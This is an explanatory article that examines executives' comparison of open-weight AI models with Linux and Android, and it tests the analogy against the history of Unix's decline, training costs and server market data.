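# The Linux and Android analogy in technology executives' arguments for open AI models

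## What are open AI models, Unix, Linux and Android?

The Linux analogy is the argument that AI models anyone can download will displace the models that companies keep on their own servers, much as the free operating system Linux displaced the commercial versions of Unix. Its best-known proponents are Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. Android, a phone system that runs on the core of Linux, often serves as a second example. But people make operating systems and AI models in quite different ways, and the strength of the argument depends largely on how much that difference matters.

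### From source code to a running program

A programmer writes a program as source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read and edit. A processor cannot run C directly, so a build process first converts the source code into object code, the binary instructions that the processor carries out. OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), a glossary entry from an industry group for software security, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it".

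The difference between source code and object code matters when a program needs repair. If a payroll program rounds tax the wrong way, someone with the source code can find the faulty line, change it and rebuild the program. Someone with only the object code can run and copy the program, but to fix the rounding they would have to decipher instructions that weren't written for people to read. Sellers of proprietary software usually ship the object code and withhold the source code.

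Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist*, a news-agency explainer from July 2024, gives Linux and the Apache web server as examples. The usual standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), which lists ten criteria for a program's distribution terms. For instance, the licence may not require a royalty or bar a business or a genetics laboratory from using the program. The source code must also be in the form that a programmer would work on, so deliberately scrambled code does not qualify.

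Anyone allowed to copy and change a project's code can make a fork, an independent version that starts from a copy. For example, a hospital group makes a fork if it copies an open-source records system, adds its own forms and then maintains the result itself. The main version of a project is called the upstream. Outsiders can offer improvements to it, and users get their updates from it. Debian, a free operating system that combines Linux with thousands of other programs, gets its kernel from an upstream that Linux's founder still maintains. The further the hospital group's fork drifts from the original, the more repairs the group has to make itself instead of getting them from the upstream.

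### Unix, Linux and Android

Unix is an operating system, the software that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie designed it around 1970 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Early copies included the source code, and universities modified it for their own needs. Berkeley received Unix in 1974 and later distributed its own version. AT&T released a commercial version, System V, in 1983.

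By the late 1980s, most Unix systems on sale descended from either System V or Berkeley's version, and the two families had different commands and code libraries. Some manufacturers put both on the same machine and let the user switch between the two "universes", which took extra disk space and meant patching everything twice. Vendors fought into the early 1990s over whose version would become the standard.

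Linux began in 1991 as the personal project of a Finnish student, Linus Torvalds. Strictly, the name refers to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which deals directly with the hardware. Torvalds's kernel behaved like that of Unix, and it soon became the missing kernel for GNU, an existing project to write a free replacement for Unix. His first licence prohibited commercial distribution. He then adopted the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone change the code and sell copies, provided they also pass on the source code. The kernel had grown to more than 23 million lines by 2018, and its developers still release new versions every few weeks. Linux went on to displace commercial Unix on most servers, though the reasons are open to debate.

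Android is Google's operating system for phones, and phones running it have been on sale since 2008. It uses the Linux kernel, with several layers of Google's software above it. Google publishes much of the source code and manufacturers such as Samsung adapt it, but Google keeps considerable control over the result.

The executives' argument also relies on lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that persists because leaving costs more than staying. For example, a bank that wrote all its software for one manufacturer's Unix in 1988 would have to pay to adapt and retest every program before moving to a rival's machines, even if those machines were cheaper. That expense is its switching cost. The Star reports that Zuckerberg objects to Apple's rules limiting what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone. Meta could avoid those rules only by giving up every customer who owns an iPhone.

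### From data to weights to answers

A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text and other material, then write training code that adjusts a neural network until it handles the material well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

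The first and most expensive stage of training a language model, pre-training, consists largely of guessing the next word. For the phrase "the capital of France is", an untrained network rates "spoon" about as likely as "Paris". The training code compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely. It repeats this process for billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, needs less computing power and more human labour. Developers reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as the solution to a sum.

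Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, runs them through the model's layers using the weights, produces the next piece of a word, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Every answer therefore takes computing power. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights on their own "inert" because most people who download a large model have nothing to run it on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model of autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, many times the working memory of a personal computer, whereas the Linux kernel runs on an old laptop.

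Building a program from its source code is cheap, and anyone who has the code can do it again after every change. Training is the equivalent step for an AI model, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat it for a leading model, even with all the ingredients.

People who want to change a finished model mostly start from the weights instead. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and the new weights would be a fork of the old ones. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads abilities more than it extends them. The teacher can be a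 closed model, because the method needs only its outputs.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers differ in how much of this chain they release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, though owners differ in how much use they allow. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application, whereas OpenAI let other companies' software send requests to GPT-5 and let customers fine-tune it, while keeping the weights to itself.

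An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind them. Moonshot AI, for example, first offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro only as an online service. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 23 October that the model was "not yet open weights" and that the company had promised them by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their arrival on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, the day after that deadline. A firm with enough hardware could then run the model itself and keep its data on its own premises, but it still had to accept the licence that Moonshot AI wrote and published on the download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

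A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or a detailed description of it. *Introducing Olmicro*, a 30 November 2026 announcement from the American research institute Ai2, describes five such models. Along with the data and code, Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that it saved partway through training. A researcher can resume training from one of these checkpoints with a different recipe. This is practical because the models are tiny. The smallest takes about a day of pre-training on a single machine with eight chips, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines. Even the largest has roughly a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

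Larger releases seldom disclose as much. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. But in August 2026 Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with a full recipe for the data. Zuckerberg nonetheless calls Meta's downloadable models "open source", a usage that many programmers reject.

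### How an argument by analogy works

In an argument by analogy, someone notes that a new case shares some features with a known case, and infers that the new case also has, or will have, a further feature of the known one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a successful example from 1934. A pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure like morphine's, and saw that one of them made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine. He guessed that the compound, meperidine, might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

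Two things can also be similar in many ways that give little support to the conclusion drawn from them. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. None of those similarities does much to produce life. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today is more like those lakes in temperature than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for it.

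In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table, with one column for each case. Likenesses run across the rows. The inference depends on the relation down the column for the known case, where the shared features must have helped cause the outcome. In this form, the executives' comparison looks roughly like this.

| | Linux and commercial Unix | Open and closed AI models |
|---|---|---|
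| Likeness | Anyone can download, run and change Linux | Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it |
| Likeness | A few firms sold the leading Unix systems | A few firms sell access to the leading closed models |
| Difference | Anyone with the code can rebuild Linux cheaply | Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Difference | Programmers can read and edit the source code | The weights are numbers that nobody wrote |
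| Outcome | Linux displaced commercial Unix | Open models will displace closed ones (inferred) |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hesse's rule arguably too restrictive. It cites Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, requires only a clear connection of some kind in the known case and no critical difference in the new one.

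For Linux, the stricter rule still seems right. Franklin had a long list of properties that repeatedly went together, and he could propose an experiment. Linux displaced Unix only once, and we cannot tell from one episode which of its features regularly go together. Android adds perhaps one more case. The inference from Linux to AI is therefore good only if the features Linux shares with open models are the ones that caused it to displace Unix, and only if no difference stops the same causes from working again. An analogy that passes this test makes its conclusion plausible but not certain. The following sections apply the test first to the history of Linux and Android, and then to lock-in, training costs, the nature of weights and the danger of releases that nobody can withdraw.

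## Which executives make the comparison, and what do they claim?

In September 2023, neither Zuckerberg nor LeCun was predicting that open models would beat closed ones. Meta had recently released the weights of its language model Llama 2, and Congress was considering how to regulate AI. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, told a Washington audience that he and his colleagues were "not zealots" about open source, that Meta kept some of its work closed, and that "closed models are good too".

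LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate's intelligence committee that the internet's infrastructure and all cloud computing services run on open-source software, and listed Linux as his first example. He argued that if one open model became an industry standard, dozens of companies would not each have to build their own. But he also said that not every model can or should be open, and that proprietary models have a role.

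Others in the industry drew on similar precedents. VentureBeat reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, credited AI's progress to open science and open-source tools in testimony to a House committee, citing PyTorch, a free toolkit from Meta for building neural networks. *Are Open AI Models Safe?*, a blog post from the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux's development, says Meta's approach is not new because open-source software already underlies the internet. PyTorch is a precedent from within AI, but it is ordinary software that is cheap to copy and rebuild, so its success is better evidence about tools for making models than about the models themselves.

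### From "industry standard" to "the Linux of AI"

Zuckerberg had been telling investors that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", a remark that TIME quotes. He expanded it into a full argument in a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which he published on 23 July 2024 alongside Meta's release of Llama 3.1.

He wrote that the big technology companies had each invested heavily in a closed version of Unix, at a time when few people could imagine another way to make such advanced software. Then Linux caught on, at first because programmers could change it as they liked and because it cost less. Later, he said, it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with more tools around it. Linux now underlies cloud computing and the systems on most mobile devices, and he expected AI to develop in a similar way.

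Much of the rest of Zuckerberg's letter concerns dependence on suppliers. He argued that developers who build on an open model can fine-tune it, keep data in-house and save money, without worrying that a supplier will change the model, rewrite the terms or withdraw the service. He then complained about Apple's rules for iPhone apps. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that closing American models would not keep them from China.

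Eight days later he repeated the comparison to investors, predicting in Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that people would look back on Llama 3.1 as the point when open AI "started to become the industry standard, just like Linux is". He expected that if many developers built on Llama, they would write tools for it and find ways to run it more cheaply, chipmakers would adapt their chips to it, and Meta could use all these improvements.

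Zuckerberg cited Meta's own record as evidence. Meta published its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project, suppliers standardised on them, and Meta saved billions of dollars. That precedent is closer to Llama than Linux is in one way, because the same company gave something away and profited from it. But the saving came from cheaper purchasing, so it doesn't show whether a closed rival's customers will leave.

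By 25 September, Zuckerberg was saying that his earlier prediction was coming true. Quartz (2024) reports that at Connect, Meta's annual conference, he said Llama had become "something of an industry standard" and was "sort of like the Linux of AI". He pointed out that closed labs were cutting their prices to compete with it. The price cuts are decent evidence that Llama put pressure on those labs, but weaker evidence that it displaced them, since a company that cuts its prices may keep its customers.

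### Phones, PCs and headsets

Phones fit this story less well, as Zuckerberg himself explained. In late July 2024 he appeared with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH. In Coconote's transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg Discusses AI Innovations*, he says of the smartphone era that "Apple basically won". He granted that more phones run Android, but said that Apple takes practically all the profits and that Android follows Apple's lead. The week before, he had counted most of the world's phones as a success for Linux in his letter.

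At SIGGRAPH, Zuckerberg's hopeful example was the personal computer. Apple built closed machines, Microsoft let many manufacturers install Windows, and Windows led the market. Zuckerberg hoped the next generation of computing would return to that pattern. But Microsoft kept Windows' source code private, and Zuckerberg conceded that it was hardly a "perfectly open company". Windows was open in the sense that it ran on many manufacturers' hardware, so a business could replace its Compaq machines with Dells and keep all its programs. It was harder for the business to stop using Microsoft's software.

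*NVIDIA and Meta CEOs Reveal Bombshell Future of GenAI, Smartglasses, VR Headsets* (Greener, 2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing Horizon OS, the operating system for Meta's headsets, as open "in the sense of Android or Windows". He meant that many hardware companies would be able to build devices for it. He said the same philosophy lay behind Llama, but he used Android as a model for the headset system.

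The Linux and Android versions of the argument support different claims, though they are easy to confuse because Android contains the Linux kernel. In the Linux version, nobody owns the standard, so a customer who dislikes one vendor can get the same system from another or maintain a fork. In the Android version, one company builds and steers the system while other companies adapt it and distribute it to a large public. Llama resembles Android more than Linux in this respect, because Meta trains each model, decides when to release it and writes the licence. Android is good evidence that a company can spread a platform very widely by giving it away, but whether it is also evidence that adopters stay independent depends on how much control the sponsor keeps.

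Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for open models without citing Linux or Android. He called Llama 2 probably the biggest event in AI in 2023 because it gave companies in every industry a starting point for building their own AI. He argued that a company has to own its AI because the AI will come to contain what the company knows. Nvidia had fine-tuned Llama into separate models for designing chips, writing code and sorting bug reports. But Huang did not expect everyone to build their own AI, just as he said he would rather have his leather jacket made for him. Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models, and he welcomed a world with both.

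### LeCun's case that open AI is inevitable

The strongest forecast came from LeCun in March 2024, before Zuckerberg's letter. He told Lex Fridman in an interview (*Transcript for Yann LeCun*) that the "inevitable direction of history" was for people to build the vast majority of AI systems on open platforms.

LeCun's main reason concerned democracy. He said people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and only a few companies could afford to train the underlying models. If some of the best models were open, other groups could fine-tune them for their own languages and values. He mentioned a founder of the Indian firm Infosys, who was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would work in all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal in local languages. These are good reasons to want open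 models, but weaker evidence that open models will prevail, except where a government can insist on them. LeCun thought the French government would insist, because it would not accept three American companies controlling what its citizens read.

At a conference in July 2025, the moderator asked LeCun how many large models the world would be using in three to five years. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he expected one or two open platforms to dominate and two or three proprietary ones to serve niches, as in operating systems today. He said almost every computer runs Linux except a few desktops and iPhones, and that servers, other phones and the small computers inside cars and other equipment far outnumber those.

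LeCun was counting machines, and his claim is defensible by that measure. At SIGGRAPH, Zuckerberg had judged the phone market by profits and by which company the others imitate, and concluded that the closed system won. Both men worked for Meta at the time and supported open models, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the same market. A forecast that open AI will "win" is therefore hard to test until its author says what counts as winning. The result could differ depending on whether the measure is open models' share of copies in use, their share of the money, or their influence on what everyone builds next.

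In June 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun gave a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) provides a transcript. LeCun said that in the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and others, along with the makers' own operating systems. People then switched, he said, to open-source software on commodity hardware (standard machines with interchangeable parts). The older systems were "completely wiped out", and he expected the same in AI. Without naming Android, he also told the audience that their phones very likely ran an open-source system, "unless you have an iPhone", and that the phones connected to towers whose software was based on Linux.

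He said the market wants open platforms because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to adapt and run locally. He called the change "inevitable" and said governments should embrace it and speed it up. He dismissed warnings about the dangers of open models as very much overstated.

Dell is an odd name on LeCun's list because it made its fortune from the kind of standard machine that replaced Sun's, and it is still in business. LeCun's account also gives two causes, cheap hardware and open software, and doesn't say how much each contributed. That matters for the analogy because an open model doesn't come with cheap hardware.

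LeCun also said that an open effort would have to outperform the closed ones, because people will simply use the best system available. His plan for this was Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would jointly train one large model. Each would use its own computers, keep its data at home and exchange only weights with the others. He said he had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leaders to take an important role in such a scheme. Tapestry held its first workshop in May 2026, a month before the speech. "Inevitable" is too strong a word if open AI's success depends on a plan this new.

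LeCun's view of who benefits from open models had also changed. In 2023 he told senators that they would help the United States stay ahead of its adversaries, but in 2026 he told the United Nations that they would free other countries from dependence on the United States and China. The history of Linux doesn't support one claim over the other.

### Weaker forecasts from other executives

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, draws a more modest lesson from operating systems. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says he learned from Windows that a closed operating system will always have an open-source counterpart, which acts as "a real check on what happens". He expected the same in AI, with perhaps a few closed models and definitely an open alternative good enough to keep any of them from taking the whole market.

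Nadella argued from how buyers behave. Companies insist on having several suppliers, he said, whereas a consumer market sometimes goes to a single winner. He did not name Linux, and his argument doesn't depend on the closed product disappearing. He also remembers the decline of the Unix vendors differently from LeCun. When he worked at Sun in 1991, he was struck that the x86 processors in ordinary PCs, with their advantages of scale, were going to take over servers too. Microsoft benefited from that change by selling closed software for those servers.

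David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, also uses Linux as an example but reaches almost the opposite conclusion to LeCun's forecast. *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (Siegel, 2026) describes his debates at MIT in the 1980s with Richard Stallman, who launched the GNU project. Siegel believed then that companies would improve software only if they controlled the code, but Stallman eventually persuaded him otherwise. Siegel now credits GNU/Linux with running most of the internet.

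But he thinks AI is becoming more closed. He writes that there are few viable open alternatives, and that the companies that publish weights have not promised to continue. He calls openness that its owner can switch off "a favor" rather than a foundation. He uses the history of software to argue for public grants of computing power, support for universities and nonprofits that build open models, and a rule that AI built with public money is open by default. He accepts that the most expensive models may stay with the largest companies.

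Three weeks after Siegel's article, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signatories include IBM, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Dell, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors' software now supports most of the internet. It never cites Linux as the precedent, although the Linux Foundation signed it.

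The signatories say that open weights give customers assurance that they won't be locked into a single provider, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They write that a strong AI ecosystem is "not a foregone conclusion", a month after LeCun called open AI inevitable. They also leave room for closed models, advising organisations to save the most powerful systems for the hardest problems and use cheaper specialised ones for the rest. The letter's purpose may explain some of this caution, since people asking a government to act have little reason to say the outcome is settled.

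Zuckerberg no longer makes the comparison in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his long essay of 10 August 2026, which mentions neither Linux nor Android. The only claim he keeps from the history of software is that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure, because more people can find their flaws and users can easily upgrade. He still calls restrictions on open models a mistake and expects such models to account for a large part of the world's AI use, but he no longer predicts that they will become the standard. He writes that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

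Most of the essay is instead about a personal AI agent that Meta would offer to everyone, with a free basic version. In 2024 Zuckerberg proposed having a copy of a model's weights as a way to avoid depending on a supplier. Someone who relies on Meta's agent would have no copy and would depend on Meta, even with the private mode he promises.

### The argument in steps

No executive sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from these statements, it runs roughly as follows.

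1. A few companies sold closed versions of Unix, and Linux displaced them.
2. Linux displaced them because it was open. It cost less, anyone could adapt it, and many contributors made it better.
3. Open models have the same advantages over closed ones.
4. Nothing about AI models prevents those advantages from having the same effect.
5. So open models will become the standard, and closed ones will keep at most a few niches. (The forecast)
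6. Anyone who builds on an open model can run it independently or change supplier.
7. So users will escape dependence on a few companies. (The benefit)
8. Restrictions on open models would delay or prevent this.
9. So governments should not restrict them. (The policy)

The executives say more about how open models resemble Linux than about what might prevent them from succeeding as Linux did. LeCun comes closest to addressing this when he admits that only a few companies can train a large model, and he offers Project Tapestry as a solution. In 2024, Zuckerberg's answer was that Meta would pay for training because it expected to benefit.

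The benefit does not depend on the forecast that open models will win. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines has some protection against a supplier's price rise whether open models have five per cent of the market or ninety-five. Open models could also win without ending dependence on a supplier, if nearly everyone used one company's models and waited for its next release.

The forecast weakens the case for the policy, because if open models are certain to prevail, restrictions are futile and government support is unnecessary. LeCun can reply that governments affect only the pace of the change, but then a restriction would only delay it. The signatories of the July 2026 letter are more consistent, because they treat the outcome as uncertain and so have a reason to ask for help. Either way, the policy also depends on the premise that releasing the weights does less harm than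 restricting them would, which Linux's commercial success cannot establish.

| Speaker | Forecast | Benefit | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Open models become the standard, as Linux did | Developers, Meta included, need no rival's permission | Don't close models to keep them from China |
| Huang, 2024 | Open and closed AI both continue | Companies own the AI that holds their knowledge | None stated |
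| Nadella, 2025 | An open alternative exists beside a few closed models | No closed model takes the whole market | None stated |
| LeCun, 2025–2026 | One or two open platforms dominate | Countries get assistants suited to their own languages and values | Embrace open AI and speed it up |
| Siegel, 2026 | AI is becoming more closed | People can see how a model was made | Pay for open AI with public and private money |
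| Signatories of the July 2026 letter | Not certain | Customers avoid lock-in | Avoid premature restrictions and widen access to computing power |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Open models get a large share of use | Power is less centralised | Don't restrict open models |

Only Zuckerberg, in 2024, and LeCun use what happened to Unix to predict that open models will win. Most of the others argue from what a customer or a country gains by having an open model available, so their case doesn't depend on that prediction.

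## Why did Linux displace Unix?

Zuckerberg's and LeCun's forecasts assume that Linux beat commercial Unix because it was open. Openness was part of the reason, but cheap hardware caused much of Unix's decline, and up to 2012 Windows, a closed system, gained more of the server market than Linux did.

### Cheap machines that could run Unix programs

A company that bought Unix in the early 1990s usually bought the operating system, the computer and the processor from the same vendor. Sun sold Solaris on its SPARC chips, IBM sold AIX on its POWER chips, and Hewlett-Packard sold HP-UX on its own chips. All of these were RISC processors, but a program built for one wouldn't run on another. Each vendor also had to recover the cost of designing its chips from a fairly small number of customers.

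Intel could spread that cost much further. Its x86 processors went into millions of ordinary PCs, and Dell, Compaq and others built servers around the same chips and competed on price. According to *Worldwide Server Market Rebounds Sharply in Fourth Quarter*, a press release from the market-research firm IDC, manufacturers shipped 8.0 million x86 servers in 2012 for $35.8 billion, or about $4,500 each. All other servers brought in about $15.5 billion from fewer than 200,000 machines, or more than $75,000 each. The second group includes mainframes and other very large computers, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Still, a customer whose work would fit on a few small machines could save a great deal.

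Those machines could run Windows, but a company that moved from Unix to Windows had to rewrite many of its programs and retrain its staff. Linux had much the same commands as Unix and offered programs much the same functions, so a programmer could often rebuild a Solaris program from its source code on a Linux machine and fix the parts that differed. This similarity gave Unix customers who wanted cheaper hardware a good reason to choose Linux, although Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed Linux as "a clone of an operating system that is 20-plus years old" (quoted in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006).

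In *The last days of Unix*, Sartain (2013) reports the views of analysts at three research firms. Errol Rasit of Gartner considered the move from RISC to x86 processors the primary cause of Unix's weakness. Jean Bozman of IDC listed several causes, including competition from Linux and Microsoft and the number of Unix programs that now ran on other companies' servers. Customers who had written their own software for Unix were slower to leave. Richard Fichera of Forrester said that banks and engineering companies had "huge portfolios of custom applications", and he predicted a long and profitable decline for Unix.

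### Linux's share of copies, sales and supercomputers

Linux overtook Unix in server shipments long before it did in revenue. In 2000, Linux had 27 per cent of server shipments and Unix had 14 per cent, according to Linux Today's *MS still owns desktop but Linux gains at server end*. But the Unix vendors were selling "fewer but bigger boxes", and Reichard's *Who's the Number-One Server Vendor?* cites IDC estimates that Unix servers brought in $29 billion that year, against $1.7 billion for Linux servers. Most of the Linux machines were at the cheap end of the market.

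Linux then moved up the server market. eWeek reported that by 2005 Gartner saw businesses replacing their smaller RISC machines with Linux servers. Network Computing's *What's Left Of Unix?* gives one Ohio bank's policy as "Run anything we can on Linux". Linux server sales were ahead of Unix server sales by the third quarter of 2012 (Prickett Morgan, 2012) and more than twice as large a year later (Kerner, 2013).

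IDC's estimates show the change in billions of dollars per quarter. The 2000 figures and the 2005 Linux figure are annual totals divided by four.

| Period | Unix servers | Linux servers | Windows servers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | Reichard |
| 2005 (third quarter for Unix and Windows) | 3.9 | 1.4 | more than 3.9 | Network Computing; eWeek |
| Third quarter of 2012 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.2 | Prickett Morgan |
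| Third quarter of 2013 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.1 | Kerner |

The growth of Windows complicates the executives' argument that Linux displaced Unix because it was open. Between 2000 and the last quarter of 2012, Unix fell from 48 per cent of all server sales to about 18 per cent. Linux rose from 3 to 20 per cent over the same period, but Windows, which was not open, rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Both Linux and Windows ran on cheap x86 machines.

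Sales figures probably understate the use of Linux, though. IDC counted the price of the hardware, and Prickett Morgan suspected "a certain amount of black art" in matching operating systems to machines, since many customers bought servers with nothing installed. Cloud computing has since favoured Linux further. Microsoft says 66 per cent of the processor cores customers rent on Azure, its cloud service, run Linux. Cloud Native Now's *Azure Linux 4.0 Signals Microsoft’s Commitment to Open Source AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the share at more than two-thirds.

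Linux completely replaced Unix on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Unix once ran 96 per cent of the machines on the list. Linux first appeared there in 1998. It ran half of the machines by 2004 and 476 of them by June 2013, according to HPCwire (2013). The last two machines without Linux were Chinese systems that used IBM's POWER chips and its version of Unix. They dropped off the list in November 2017, according to Slashdot's *All 500 of the World's Top 500 Supercomputers Are Running Linux* (2017).

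By 2026 Linux no longer depended on cheap standard hardware. The fastest machine in TOP500's June *Highlights* (2026) is LineShine in Shenzhen, which has a custom processor and a proprietary network and runs Kylin, a Chinese system based on Linux. In 1990 a country that designed its own processor would also have had to license a Unix or write its own operating system.

### What the GPL contributed

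Linux's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires a company that distributes a changed version to offer the source code to the people who receive it, on the same terms. If a server maker improves Linux to run well on 64 processors instead of eight and ships that version, its competitors can obtain the code and use it too. The company loses an exclusive feature, but its competitors cannot do what the Unix vendors had done, which was to add private features to common code and use them to hold on to customers.

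The GPL's obligation to share source code applies only to distribution, so a company that runs a modified Linux on its own servers can keep its changes secret. It also doesn't cover ordinary programs that run on top of the kernel, which is why Oracle could sell a closed database for Linux. If the GPL had forced Oracle to publish the database's source code, Oracle and many of its customers would presumably have avoided Linux.

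The GPL probably helped to keep Linux from splitting up as Unix had, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. FreeBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley's Unix, also ran on x86 machines and was also familiar to Unix users, but it never attracted as much support from large companies as Linux did. The reason may be its licence, which lets anyone turn it into a closed product. It may also be that an AT&T subsidiary sued over Berkeley's code in 1992, and the case lasted until 1994, just when Linux was gaining developers. The Apache web server became a standard under a licence that also allows closed versions, so open-source software can succeed without the GPL.

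### Companies that earned their money elsewhere

In December 2000, IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, said the company would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. This was a large sum compared with worldwide sales of Linux servers, which had just reached $1.7 billion. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who led IBM's Linux initiative, recalls that IBM also played a leading role in organising the group of companies that later became the Linux Foundation.

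IBM could afford to help give away an operating system because it sold complements. A complement is a product that makes another more valuable, so a firm that sells one gains when the other is cheap. IBM sold servers, databases and consulting, and customers who paid nothing for the operating system had more to spend on those. Intel also gained, because customers who moved from Solaris to Linux usually switched from Sun's chips to Intel's as well. Red Hat sold tested updates and support for a system that anyone could copy. Citing IDC, Red Hat reported that it had 32.7 per cent of the worldwide market for server operating systems in 2017, second to Microsoft.

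IBM was also the largest seller of Unix. Sartain reports that it had 56 per cent of worldwide Unix server sales in 2012, while Oracle, which had bought Sun, had 19 per cent. Linux took customers from IBM as well, but IBM could sell them something else. It persuaded some of them to run Linux on its mainframes, and IDC named that as one reason for the mainframes' excellent sales at the end of 2012. Sun depended more on Solaris and the machines that ran it.

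In 2009 Microsoft also contributed more than 20,000 lines of code to the Linux kernel under the GPL, mainly so that Linux would run well inside Hyper-V, its software for dividing one server into several virtual ones. Customers who insisted on Linux could then run it on top of a Microsoft product. Microsoft says that by 2011 it was among the top five companies contributing to Linux.

The Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017) describes the community of more than 15,000 developers who had contributed to the kernel as Linux's real strength. By the mid-2010s, however, developers paid by their employers to work on the kernel were writing more than four-fifths of the changes. Volunteers started Linux, but salaried engineers at companies with a commercial reason to employ them largely built the version that replaced Unix in banks and data centres.

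### The desktop and the iPhone

Linux has been just as free on desktop computers as on servers, but it lost badly to Windows on desktops. Windows made up 92 per cent of desktop systems shipped in 2000, up from 89 per cent the year before, while Linux had less than 2 per cent, according to Webster (2001), in *Microsoft tightens the vise on desktop OS market*. Linux still had less than 5 per cent of desktops and laptops around 2017, when it ran every supercomputer in the TOP500, IBTimes UK reported.

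Most of the causes that helped Linux on servers were either missing on the desktop or worked against Linux there. PCs were already cheap and interchangeable, and Windows ran on all of them, so a customer who switched to Linux saved nothing on hardware. People's documents and programs were in Windows formats, so compatibility favoured Microsoft. Few desktop users could do anything with source code. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat cite a 1999 paper by Kuan, who argued that open source suits products whose best-paying users are programmers, such as engineering tools, while closed development suits word processors and spreadsheets.

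Piracy could erase even Linux's price advantage. Ballmer complained in 2002 that a Beijing bookstore was selling pirated Windows for $2.50, and that for most people in China "Linux and Windows cost the same amount of money".

Apple's iPhone system, iOS, survived competition from a free system, Android. Apple sells the operating system, the phone and the processor as one product, much as Sun did with its servers. Cheaper Android phones took most of the market by number, but Apple kept selling its phones this way, and Zuckerberg has conceded that it takes nearly all the profit in smartphones. Apple's customers were willing to pay extra for the whole phone, whereas a bank that buys a thousand servers cares mostly about how much work it gets per dollar.

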